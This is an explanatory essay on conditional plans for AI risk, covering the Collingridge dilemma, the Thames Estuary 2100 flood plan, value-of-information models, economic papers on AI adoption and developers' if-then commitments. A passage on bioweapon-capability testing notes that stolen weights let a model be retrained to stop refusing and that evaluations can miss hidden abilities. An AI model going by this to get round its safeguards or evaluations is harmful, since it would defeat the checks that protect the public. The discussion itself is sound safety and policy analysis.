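# Conditional plans for AI: acting now while committing to respond to later evidence

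## Acting now, waiting, and planning to respond

A conditional plan is one adopted now that ties each later action to the evidence that would trigger it. Governments, companies and funders can write such plans for artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody knows how dangerous AI will become or how soon. Some of the harms under discussion are gradual, such as lost jobs. Others would be sudden and very large, such as an AI model guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, or a system that its makers can no longer control.

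Acting early on these risks means acting on weak evidence. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, and they draw a warning from public health about preparing for one forecast. Influenza topped the British government's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people pass on before they feel ill, such as covid-19. If legislators build an AI law around today's best guess, it could likewise burden harmless products and miss the danger that arises.

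Waiting is also risky. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, set out the argument in 2024, when academics, company executives and politicians were calling for "evidence-based policy" on AI. If a legislature starts work only after a model has shown a dangerous capability, and then needs another 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late. For the worst harms, the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself, so useful evidence has to come earlier, from tests of what a model can do rather than from what somebody has already done with it. The newsletter also suggested that some people calling for evidence before regulation may have wanted no regulation at all.

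This bind is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote a more careful version from the same book, in which Collingridge claims that people cannot know enough about a young technology's harms to *warrant* controlling it. They may well suspect harm early on but lack a justification that would persuade others.

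*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, helps explain the common cause of both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is still changing, and its effects typically show only after people have built it into products, sold them widely and arranged their work around them. Those same arrangements make the technology hard to change. But Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. The remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from his work include keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing technologies whose errors people can still correct.

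A conditional plan applies this thinking to the decision itself. The planners decide how to respond while the technology is new, but wait to act until the evidence comes in. This eases only part of the dilemma, because somebody still has to carry out the response later, when the technology has customers and investors who will defend it.

### The parts of a conditional plan

For example, the caretaker of a village school heated by oil might read the tank gauge every morning and order a delivery when it shows 400 litres or less. Delivery takes ten days. In winter the school burns about 30 litres a day, so it will use about 300 litres before the oil arrives, leaving about 100 in case of a cold spell.

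The oil level is the *indicator*, the quantity someone watches. The *trigger* is 400 litres, the value at which the planned action falls due, and the *response* is the order. The ten days are the *lead time*, which is how long the response takes to put in place after the decision to begin. The *default* is what happens while the oil stays above the trigger or nobody decides, which here is that no order goes out. Someone also needs the authority to decide. The caretaker may order without a signature from the head teacher, who is sometimes away for a week.

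These parts depend on one another. If the supplier needed twenty days to deliver, the trigger would have to rise to 700 litres. If the caretaker checked the gauge only on Mondays, most of a week's oil could be used before she noticed, and the trigger would have to rise by almost 200 litres.

Several other ways of handling the oil resemble this one but aren't conditional plans. Under a fixed rule, the school buys 1,000 litres on the first of every month, whatever the gauge shows. Under wait-and-see, nobody orders oil or promises to. If a head teacher promises parents that the school will "stay flexible" about heating, they could never show that she broke her promise, because she named no quantity and no person. Hedging means choosing something that works tolerably in any winter, such as a stock of electric heaters. It combines well with a conditional plan because it doesn't depend on the gauge,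 which can stick.

The same distinctions apply to AI. A law that requires the same tests for every model from next January is a fixed rule. Stronger network security is a hedge because it is useful whether or not AI models turn out to be good at breaking into networks. A conditional plan requires rather little at first. In the version Transformer describes, companies must have a plan and test their models regularly, but they face restrictions only if a test result warrants them. This lets decision-makers wait for evidence that could improve their choice, an advantage that economists can estimate as option value.

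Four instruments apply the idea to AI, and they pin down different parts of it.

- In an if-then commitment, a form that Holden Karnofsky and others developed, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) promises that if a model has a given capability, given safeguards will be in place, and that the model will wait if they are not. This settles the indicator, the trigger and the response. When the commitment is voluntary, it tends to leave the company as judge of its own case.
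- A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The date and the default are certain, while the evidence that should decide the renewal stays open, which puts this instrument closest to a fixed rule.
- Staged regulation raises or lowers legal duties in steps as evidence, capability or use changes. Legislators settle the steps and the power to impose them, and may leave the exact trigger to a regulator.
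- Funding released on a trigger is money that a government or foundation sets aside now and pays out when, say, unemployment passes a certain rate. It settles where the resources come from and so shortens the lead time. How best to spend them can remain open until the day.

### Ecosystems, policies and pathways

This approach comes from outside AI. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat their policies as experiments and learn from them. Its early applications were in environmental management, where *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978) set out methods for managing systems that nobody can fully predict.

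*Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of that work from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, describes how environmental programmes get stuck. Managers choose a scheme on poor information, the scheme needs a large investment, and the investment makes them increasingly committed to it, until changing course is extremely difficult. Canada's spraying against an insect called the spruce budworm is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. The spraying saved the forest industry and many jobs, but years of it left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks, and by then the ways out were few and expensive.

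The remedy, adaptive management, has managers keep observing after a programme starts and budget from the outset for correcting it. IIASA's summary does not include agreeing beforehand which observation leads to which correction. That omission may matter because, according to Decision Research's *Learning and Adaptive Management*, the approach has rarely succeeded in practice, and inflexible institutions that thwart the learning are part of the reason. This is one research group's judgement, not a count of cases, but it fits the pattern IIASA described thirty years earlier, in which people can learn that a programme is failing and still not change it.

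Policy analysts have developed conditional plans under another name. *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996), a climate study that the research organisation RAND reissued, compared plans built on best estimates with a strategy that allows midcourse corrections. The best-estimate plans could fail severely where the estimates were wrong, while the adaptive strategy avoided significant errors, a result described in the abstract as unsurprising. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave gave such strategies a definite structure, which they called adaptive policies. Planners choose "signposts", the information they will track, and set a "trigger" for each, the critical value beyond which a further action starts. In the version that Haasnoot and colleagues describe, planners put a basic plan into effect at once, together with measures that protect it, such as hedges, and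 hold the remaining actions back until a trigger event occurs.

Haasnoot and colleagues added the order in which actions can follow one another. Every measure has a "sell-by date", when it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Planners draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with transfer stations where one measure reaches its sell-by date and others remain available. The dates can be approximate, such as about 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. The map also shows which early choices rule out later ones. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method in an exercise based on a real water management problem that the Dutch government faced in the Rhine delta. They quote a warning that following a single plan over the years cannot prove that the method behind it works, unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

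### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The clearest working example of a conditional plan is the one that the Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, published in 2012 to protect London and the Thames Estuary from the sea. The danger is that storm surges in the North Sea push water up the river on top of a high tide. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river, protects London along with about 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and smaller gates. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, these defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes.

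The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of times the Barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. These reviews change the dates when it will raise the defences in each phase, but not the heights.

Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how the planners arrive at a date. For each indicator they find the value at which a new defence has to be working, which they call the threshold. They project the indicator forward from its recorded rate of change to see when it will get there. Then they count back by the time that planning and construction take. The result is the "decision point", and this, rather than the threshold, is the plan's trigger.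 If the water rises steadily, the sum is the one for the school's oil tank turned upside down:

trigger = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time)

Because the rate is uncertain, the planners use a range of projections around the best estimate and time the decision to allow for that range.

Mean sea level at Southend, near the estuary's mouth, rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At the faster rate, a lead time of five years puts the trigger 18 millimetres below the threshold, and fifteen years puts it 54 millimetres below. The Environment Agency had to make a correction of about this size in the first full update of the plan, when it raised the time needed to plan the upgrades downstream of the Barrier from five years to between ten and fifteen (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*).

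The same update moved the decision on the Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 because the Agency had concluded that planning and approval needed more time before construction could begin. Faster sea-level rise was not the reason, since whatever replaces or improves the Barrier must still be in operation by 2070. The deadline for higher defences upstream of the Barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and in that case the 2021 review had already pointed to a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for the tides. The update also kept every option for the Barrier open, because their costs and benefits had become more similar. While the plan was being developed, the worst case for the rise in extreme water levels by 2100 had been lowered from 4.2 metres to 2.7, and this large revision did not change the works due in the near term.

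The indicators are harder to read than the formula suggests. To keep the Barrier reliable, the Agency wants no more than 50 closures a year on average. There were exactly 50 in the twelve months from mid-2013, but only two other years have had more than ten, and the 2021 review found no statistically significant upward trend. A trigger based on a single year would have given a false alarm. The Agency therefore projects the level of the highest regular tides and uses it to estimate when the average will reach the limit. Ramsbottom and Reeder also warn of the opposite error, that a change may not show up in the monitoring until it is too late to respond. They advise planners to stay in close touch with the scientists who make the forecasts, so even this approach of watching and responding relies on prediction.

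The Agency also has only partial authority over the defences. It maintains 12 per cent of the more than 3,000 fixed defences, or 39 per cent of their total length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an Act of 1879 lets the Agency bring a neglected defence up to standard and charge the owner. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences.

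So far the plan has shown that an agency can monitor indicators for a decade and change its deadlines when the evidence changes. The expensive responses are still to come. The first round of higher defences downstream and the decision about the Barrier are both due by 2040, and until then nobody will know whether the money and political will arrive on time.

Planners for AI would also lack some advantages that Thames planners have. The water rises by millimetres a year, on a record more than a century long, whereas Mengesha and colleagues note that AI capabilities can emerge abruptly. Without a steady rate, planners can't multiply it by the lead time to estimate how much will change before a response is ready. The sea also doesn't react to the plan. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive rules as the default for new technologies, but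 expects companies and others to react to those rules, for instance by circumvention or backlash. One partial answer is to shorten the lead time. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to know well before a threshold is crossed who will act, and with what legal authority, money and expertise.

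## What a conditional plan is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of AI model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous and nobody restricts it, it will cause harm equal to 200 units, on whatever scale the government uses to compare harm with money. Restricting the model prevents all of the harm but costs 20 units in lost services and enforcement, whether or not the model is dangerous.

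Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 200 = 40, while restricting now costs 20. If these were the only choices, the government should restrict now, even though there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless.

The government could instead adopt a conditional plan, spending 2 on monitoring and restricting the model only if the monitoring finds danger. If the monitoring never errs and officials always act on it, the government always pays 2 and has a one-in-five chance of paying another 20, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.

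The saving comes from the *value of information*, which is how much better one expects to do by deciding after learning something than by deciding without it:

value of information = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown fact, such as whether the model is dangerous, and U measures how good the result of action a is. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and "max" means choosing the best action. The decision-maker learns θ before choosing in the first term and after choosing in the second. A government that learned the truth for free would face an average cost of 4, and one that had to guess would face a cost of 20, so perfect information is worth 16. Monitoring costs 2, which leaves a gain of 14.

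This value can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if they would do the same thing whatever they learned.

### Missed dangers, false alarms and broken promises

Real monitoring makes mistakes, and governments don't always do what they planned. Let h be the detection rate, the chance that monitoring raises the alarm if the model is dangerous, and let f be the chance of a false alarm if it is harmless. Let k be the follow-through, the probability that the government restricts the model once the alarm has sounded. With p for the probability of danger, L for the harm, c for the cost of restriction and m for the cost of monitoring, the plan's expected cost is

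m + p[hk·c + (1 − hk)L] + (1 − p)f·k·c

The square brackets cover the case of a dangerous model, which the government either catches and restricts, at cost c, or fails to stop, at cost L. The last term is the cost of restricting harmless models. With a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the expression equals 42 − 27.2k.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 |
| Restrict now | 20 |
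| Plan with a perfect signal and full follow-through | 6 |
| Plan with h = 0.8, f = 0.1 and full follow-through (k = 1) | 14.8 |
| The same plan with k = 0.8 | 20.2 |
| The same plan with k = 0.5 | 28.4 |

With full follow-through, more than half of the 14.8 comes from dangers that the monitoring misses (0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 8). The plan beats restricting now only if k exceeds about 0.81. Even if follow-through is certain, the detection rate must exceed about 0.66. These conditions are demanding, even though the plan looked more than three times as good as immediate restriction when everything worked.

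The formula also gives a rule for setting the trigger. A more sensitive trigger catches more dangers but raises more false alarms. With full follow-through, each extra percentage point of detection adds 0.36 to the plan's value and each extra point of false alarms subtracts 0.16, so making the trigger more sensitive is worthwhile as long as each added point of detection brings fewer than 2.25 points of false alarms.

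People who disagree about how likely the danger is may still agree on the conditional plan. Someone who puts the probability at 5 per cent would rather do nothing (an expected loss of 10) than restrict now (20), while someone who puts it at 25 per cent would rather restrict now (20) than do nothing (50). With full follow-through, the plan's expected loss is 6.7 on the first estimate and 17.5 on the second, so both people should prefer it. It is the best of the three choices for any estimate between about 3 and 30 per cent.

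### Restricting too late

Restriction often works less well after the alarm than it would today, a difference the example has so far left out. If a company has already published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), a government can't recall the copies.

Let e be the share of the harm that a late restriction prevents. With the imperfect monitoring above and full follow-through, the plan's loss is 46.8 − 32e. If late restriction prevents 90 per cent of the harm, the loss is 18 and the plan still beats restricting now, though the follow-through required rises to more than 0.92. If it prevents only half, the loss is 30.8. The plan breaks even with restricting now when late restriction prevents about 84 per cent of the harm, or 65 per cent with a perfect signal.

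A late restriction may also be more expensive, as Collingridge warned, but this matters less in the example. If late restriction still prevented all of the harm, the plan would be slightly cheaper than restricting now even if the late restriction cost 41 instead of 20.

### Quasi-option value

Economists studying land use first worked out how irreversible choices change the value of waiting. A developer who leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build on it next year, but nobody can restore the valley once it is gone. The usual cost-benefit calculation replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average and compared the totals. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, writing the same year, showed that this is wrong for such choices because it ignores that whoever leaves the valley alone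 can decide again later, knowing more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having made the same mistake.

Arrow and Fisher called the missing benefit *quasi-option value*. It is the extra value of an action that keeps later choices open, given that one will learn more. In a model with two periods, where d is the choice between building and preserving in the second period and B is its benefit,

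quasi-option value = E[max B(d, θ)] − max E[B(d, θ)]

This looks just like the value of information, but it applies only if the valley is still there in the second period. Fisher therefore calls it a conditional value of information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that it differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

The AI example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the signal is perfect and free, but late restriction prevents only half of the harm. A government that waits and learns nothing expects a loss of 40, whether or not it restricts later. One that waits and learns the truth expects a loss of 0.2 × (20 + 100) = 24. The quasi-option value, which measures the gain from learning if the government waits, is therefore 16. But the government should restrict now, because its loss would then be only 20.

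In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approached the same problem from the investor's side. They treated the chance to build a factory like a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Their option value is how much more the opportunity is worth when the investor can invest now or later than when the investor must choose between now and never.

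Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how quasi-option value relates to Dixit and Pindyck's option value. In one example, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so investing now has an expected profit of 1. If the investor values a gain in the second period at 90 per cent of the same gain today, postponing the project without learning anything is worth 0.9, while learning first and investing only in the good case is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.45. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 0.35, because it counts only the gain over investing now. Both measures lead to the decision to wait. If the investor valued later gains at less than two-thirds of present ones, investing now would be better, although the quasi-option value would still be positive.

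Traeger's general rule is to start a project now only if the expected profit from starting now exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to do the project later without learning anything. Traeger also shows that the two option values are equal only in special cases, whereas Fisher had argued that they were equivalent.

### Why learning does not always favour waiting

In the valley, only building is irreversible, so expecting to learn more is a reason to hold off. With AI, acting and waiting can both be hard to undo. Harm from AI may be permanent, but the money and effort spent on regulation also can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

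Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict in pollution control. When a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, the money can't be recovered if the smoke proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the pollution stays in the air for decades, each year of delay does damage that no later policy can undo, so the government also has a reason to act sooner than an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would recommend.

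In Pindyck's basic model the government can make one permanent cut in emissions, and none of the cost is recoverable. The damage done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably over time. Without uncertainty, the government should act when the damage reaches the level at which benefits equal costs. With uncertainty, it should wait for a higher level:

trigger = break-even level × γ / (γ − 1)

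γ is greater than 1 and falls towards 1 as the damage becomes more predictable. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, and damage that has no trend but a volatility of 20 per cent a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice the break-even level. At a volatility of 10 per cent, γ is only about 1.4. Pollution that lingers longer lowers the break-even level, and so lowers the level of damage at which the government should act.

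*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies this tension. Someone who expects to learn more may want to pollute less today, to avoid permanent damage, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment that goes to waste. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning calls for lower emissions at first if pollution is permanent and controlling it involves no irrecoverable cost. If some of the cost is irrecoverable, faster learning can call for either lower or higher emissions at first.

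Larry Epstein had already found this ambiguity in a more general setting in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). He compares two people who face the same uncertainty today, except that one will receive better information before the next decision. Information is better if anyone using it, whatever their goals, would do at least as well as they would with the other person's information. Epstein asks whether the person who expects better information should act differently today.

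If today's choice is all or nothing, as with the valley, expecting better information later can never make the irreversible act more attractive, because information is useful only to someone who still has a choice. Epstein gets a similar result for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the more farmland they should keep.

But the result doesn't extend to every gradual choice. Epstein's counterexample is a household deciding how much of its wealth to spend now. A household that will soon know more may save less rather than more, even though spending is irreversible, because better information can help it live well on smaller savings.

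In general, whether better information later calls for doing more or less today depends on how the benefit of doing slightly more today varies with what one will believe tomorrow. If that benefit is a convex function of the later belief, meaning that its graph curves upwards, better information calls for doing more today, and if the graph curves downwards, it calls for doing less. If the function is neither convex nor concave, some improvements in information call for doing more today and others for doing less.

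Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) turned this into a condition on attitudes to risk, for a product that may prove toxic. Expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's *prudence*, or how strongly they want to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. With the utility functions economists use most often, that requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, which is lower than many economists assume. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* suggests that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

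So theory alone can't settle whether to restrict AI early. The answer depends on how fast people learn, how fast the danger grows, and which losses from restricting early or from waiting could be recovered. Climate economists have estimated the equivalent factors for climate policy. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. The studies it cites typically find that, with realistic numbers, the permanence of emissions outweighs the case for waiting and supports a carbon tax soon. AI researchers have far less data for such a calculation.

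### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have nevertheless begun to model the choice for AI, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how society learns.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which every sector using it suffers damage and some of them can't switch back. Their example of a sector that can't switch back is a school system that relies on language models and then finds that they harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Society learns about the risk only as time passes, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

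Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. The probability μ that the technology will ever lead to disaster falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if there is going to be one. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent.

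The best policy is to let the safest sectors adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped in a disaster. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up. In the example, half of the adopting sectors can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

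Surprisingly, a better technology spreads more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that faster growth also makes the eventual damage larger. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year, so the discounted value of a stream of damage that grows with the technology is seven times as large at the higher growth rate as at the lower one. The second reason is that more of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

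In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since uses that badly harm society, such as spreading disinformation, can be profitable. Taxes that differ by sector would correct both problems. If such taxes are impractical, barring the most dangerous sectors until a set date can still be better than no regulation. A date can serve as the trigger in this model because time that passes without damage is evidence that the technology is safe.

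Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He argues that in many cases people discover a technology's harms only by using it. Laboratory tests can reveal a product's direct effects, but they can't easily show how pupils will respond to an AI tutor over several years, or how a new social media algorithm will change its users' behaviour.

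His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b and, if it is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that it is harmful. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second. If nobody could learn anything, the planner should adopt AI only if μ is below b/d. If the planner can learn through use and can also withdraw AI later, full adoption is worthwhile whenever

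μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and δ = 0.9, this raises the limit from 25 per cent to about 39 per cent. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 35 per cent expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but expects to gain about 0.59 in the second by continuing only if AI proves safe.

If nobody can withdraw AI once it is in use, learning brings the levels of adoption that an optimist and a pessimist should choose closer together. With the same numbers and no chance to learn, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 20 per cent would adopt AI fully, and one who puts it at 26 per cent would not adopt it at all. When they can learn through use, the first should adopt it at about 69 per cent and the second at about 47 per cent.

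The table gives Gans's results for early adoption, compared with a world where nobody learns anything. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI in that world, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

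The two models fit different dangers. A company can test whether an AI model helps with building biological weapons before releasing it, so waiting for that evidence only delays the release. Nobody can measure AI's effect on employment until employers use it, so a plan triggered by the unemployment rate has to allow enough adoption to produce the evidence. Gans's argument for speed is much weaker when the harm is very large. If the damage were 100 times the benefit, the limit in his formula would fall below 2 per cent, even though the planner could still withdraw AI afterwards.

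Preparing for harm also changes the value of learning. A government that has already invested in retraining workers or defending networks would lose less if AI proved harmful, so it has less reason to use AI early to find out whether it is. When people learn about harm in the laboratory and adoption is irreversible, the same preparations make faster adoption more attractive.

### Speed limits and safety research

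Two papers from 2026 extend these models. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about harm or gains more from success than society does.

They recommend a cap on how far the firm may go in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The firm may stay below the cap, because if even a risk-loving firm decides to hold back, society should be glad that it did. This rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm secretly knows and however risk-loving it is.

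Such a moving cap is a conditional plan. Many plans suffer from *time inconsistency*, meaning that the plan that was best beforehand is no longer the one the planner prefers when the time comes to act. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, their cap is the only rule that both gives the worst-case guarantee and avoids this problem. However, they assume that the regulator wants what society wants and can enforce any limit. Real regulators face lobbying, elections and tight budgets, so they may abandon even a time-consistent plan.

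The other paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), considers what happens during the wait. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is a different economist from Joshua Gans.) In this paper, slowing down is valuable because it gives researchers time to make AI safer. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and also promises not to delay AI by more than a year, so that a rival can't take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

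Gan's scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. The two promises leave at most 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

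Gan's solution is to do the safety research first and develop AI along the original path later. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a company that starts a year late can repeat the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent even with the least productive safety research that the policy allows for, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, and all of it in the first two years. If a regulator could be sure that safety research would be as productive as the scenario assumes, it could choose a policy under which customers lose only 4.1 per cent. The difference gives some idea of what better evidence would be worth.

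A pause that begins only after the risk has passed the ceiling can't undo the risk people have already run, so the trigger for a pause has to allow for the lead time of the research.

Competition can also stop a company from waiting, even when waiting is best for everyone collectively. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which spending more time on safety research makes a catastrophe less likely but gives a rival the chance to deploy first.

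### When a conditional plan is worth nothing

The evidence may arrive too late. In the opening example, if the alarm sounds only after the harm is done, the government pays for monitoring, suffers the harm and then pays for a useless restriction. With full follow-through, the expected cost is 46.8, compared with 40 for doing nothing. The plan beats doing nothing only if late restriction prevents at least 21 per cent of the harm.

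A signal can arrive in time and still be too weak to change the decision. Suppose the monitoring detects only half of dangerous models and raises false alarms for 10 per cent of harmless ones. After a clean result, the probability of danger falls from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent, but the expected harm is about 24, which is still more than the 20 that restriction costs. The government would restrict the model whatever the result, so it should restrict at once and save the 2 that monitoring costs. If restriction cost 150 instead, the government wouldn't restrict the model even after an alarm from the better monitoring, because the expected harm would then be about 133.

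Without follow-through, the plan costs 42, which is the cost of doing nothing plus the cost of monitoring. Partial follow-through can also leave a government worse off, because it may decide against restricting the model now if it expects to act later. If it adopts the plan expecting a cost of 14.8 and then acts on only half of the alarms, the average cost is 28.4, which is 8.4 more than if it had restricted the model at the start.

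## If-then commitments by AI developers

AI developers that make if-then commitments have to define the danger, the tests for it and the necessary safeguards themselves, whereas the government in the example above knew what to monitor for. Holden Karnofsky set out the standard form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If they aren't, the developer delays the model's release or further development. Regulators could also enforce such commitments.

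The indicator is the result of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The promise to delay means that if the safeguards take longer to build than the developer expected, the developer postpones the release.

### A worked example

Karnofsky works through the example of chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. An AI model that could advise as well as an expert would give the same help to anyone with access to it.

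The trigger in this example is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. Karnofsky suggests that this person would probably have a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 per cent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

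The response has two parts, deployment safeguards and security for the model's weights. The safeguards must ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get such advice. A developer can train the model to refuse, use another AI system to spot harmful requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. A "red team" then attacks these safeguards and certifies them only if it can't get past them. Security must make it highly unlikely that a terrorist group could steal the weights. A developer needs both, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer that can't provide both should not release such a model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development when tests show that the trigger is close.

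Testing for the trigger is difficult. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried without it. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each cheaper and less direct than the one before:

- Volunteers attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory, using a harmless stand-in for the real agent. This is still slow and expensive.
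- A human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a chat service. The transcripts show where expert help matters most, and testers can turn them into automatic questions for real models.
- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology. Most evaluations were of this kind when Karnofsky wrote.

The cheap tests are deliberately easier than making a weapon, so they are more informative when a model fails. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that answers them all may or may not be dangerous, so the developer must either run a more expensive test or assume that it is. Either result can be misleading. A model that fails may have an ability that better prompts, further training or extra tools would bring out, and a model that passes may have memorised the answers.

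Like the Thames planners, developers therefore leave a safety buffer by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. In its first policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned to test its models each time their "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the alarm at one-sixth of the level of concern. A model just below the alarm at one test would then reach at most four-sixths of that level by the next, leaving some room for training to continue during testing.

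This calculation is only useful if testers can tell how far a model is from the danger. Anthropic (2026), which publishes a log of changes to its policy, reports that its methods could not predict this with confidence during the first year, and that in one field it relied on observation and rough predictions. It also finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A longer interval calls for an earlier trigger, because a model can get closer to the danger before the next test.

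### Agreeing on the plan without agreeing on the date

The main attraction of an if-then commitment is that people can support it while disagreeing about when the danger will come. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect the commitment to bring in strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models are decades away, or will never come, will expect it to require little more than the tests. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, people who put the danger at 5 per cent and at 25 per cent both preferred the conditional plan.

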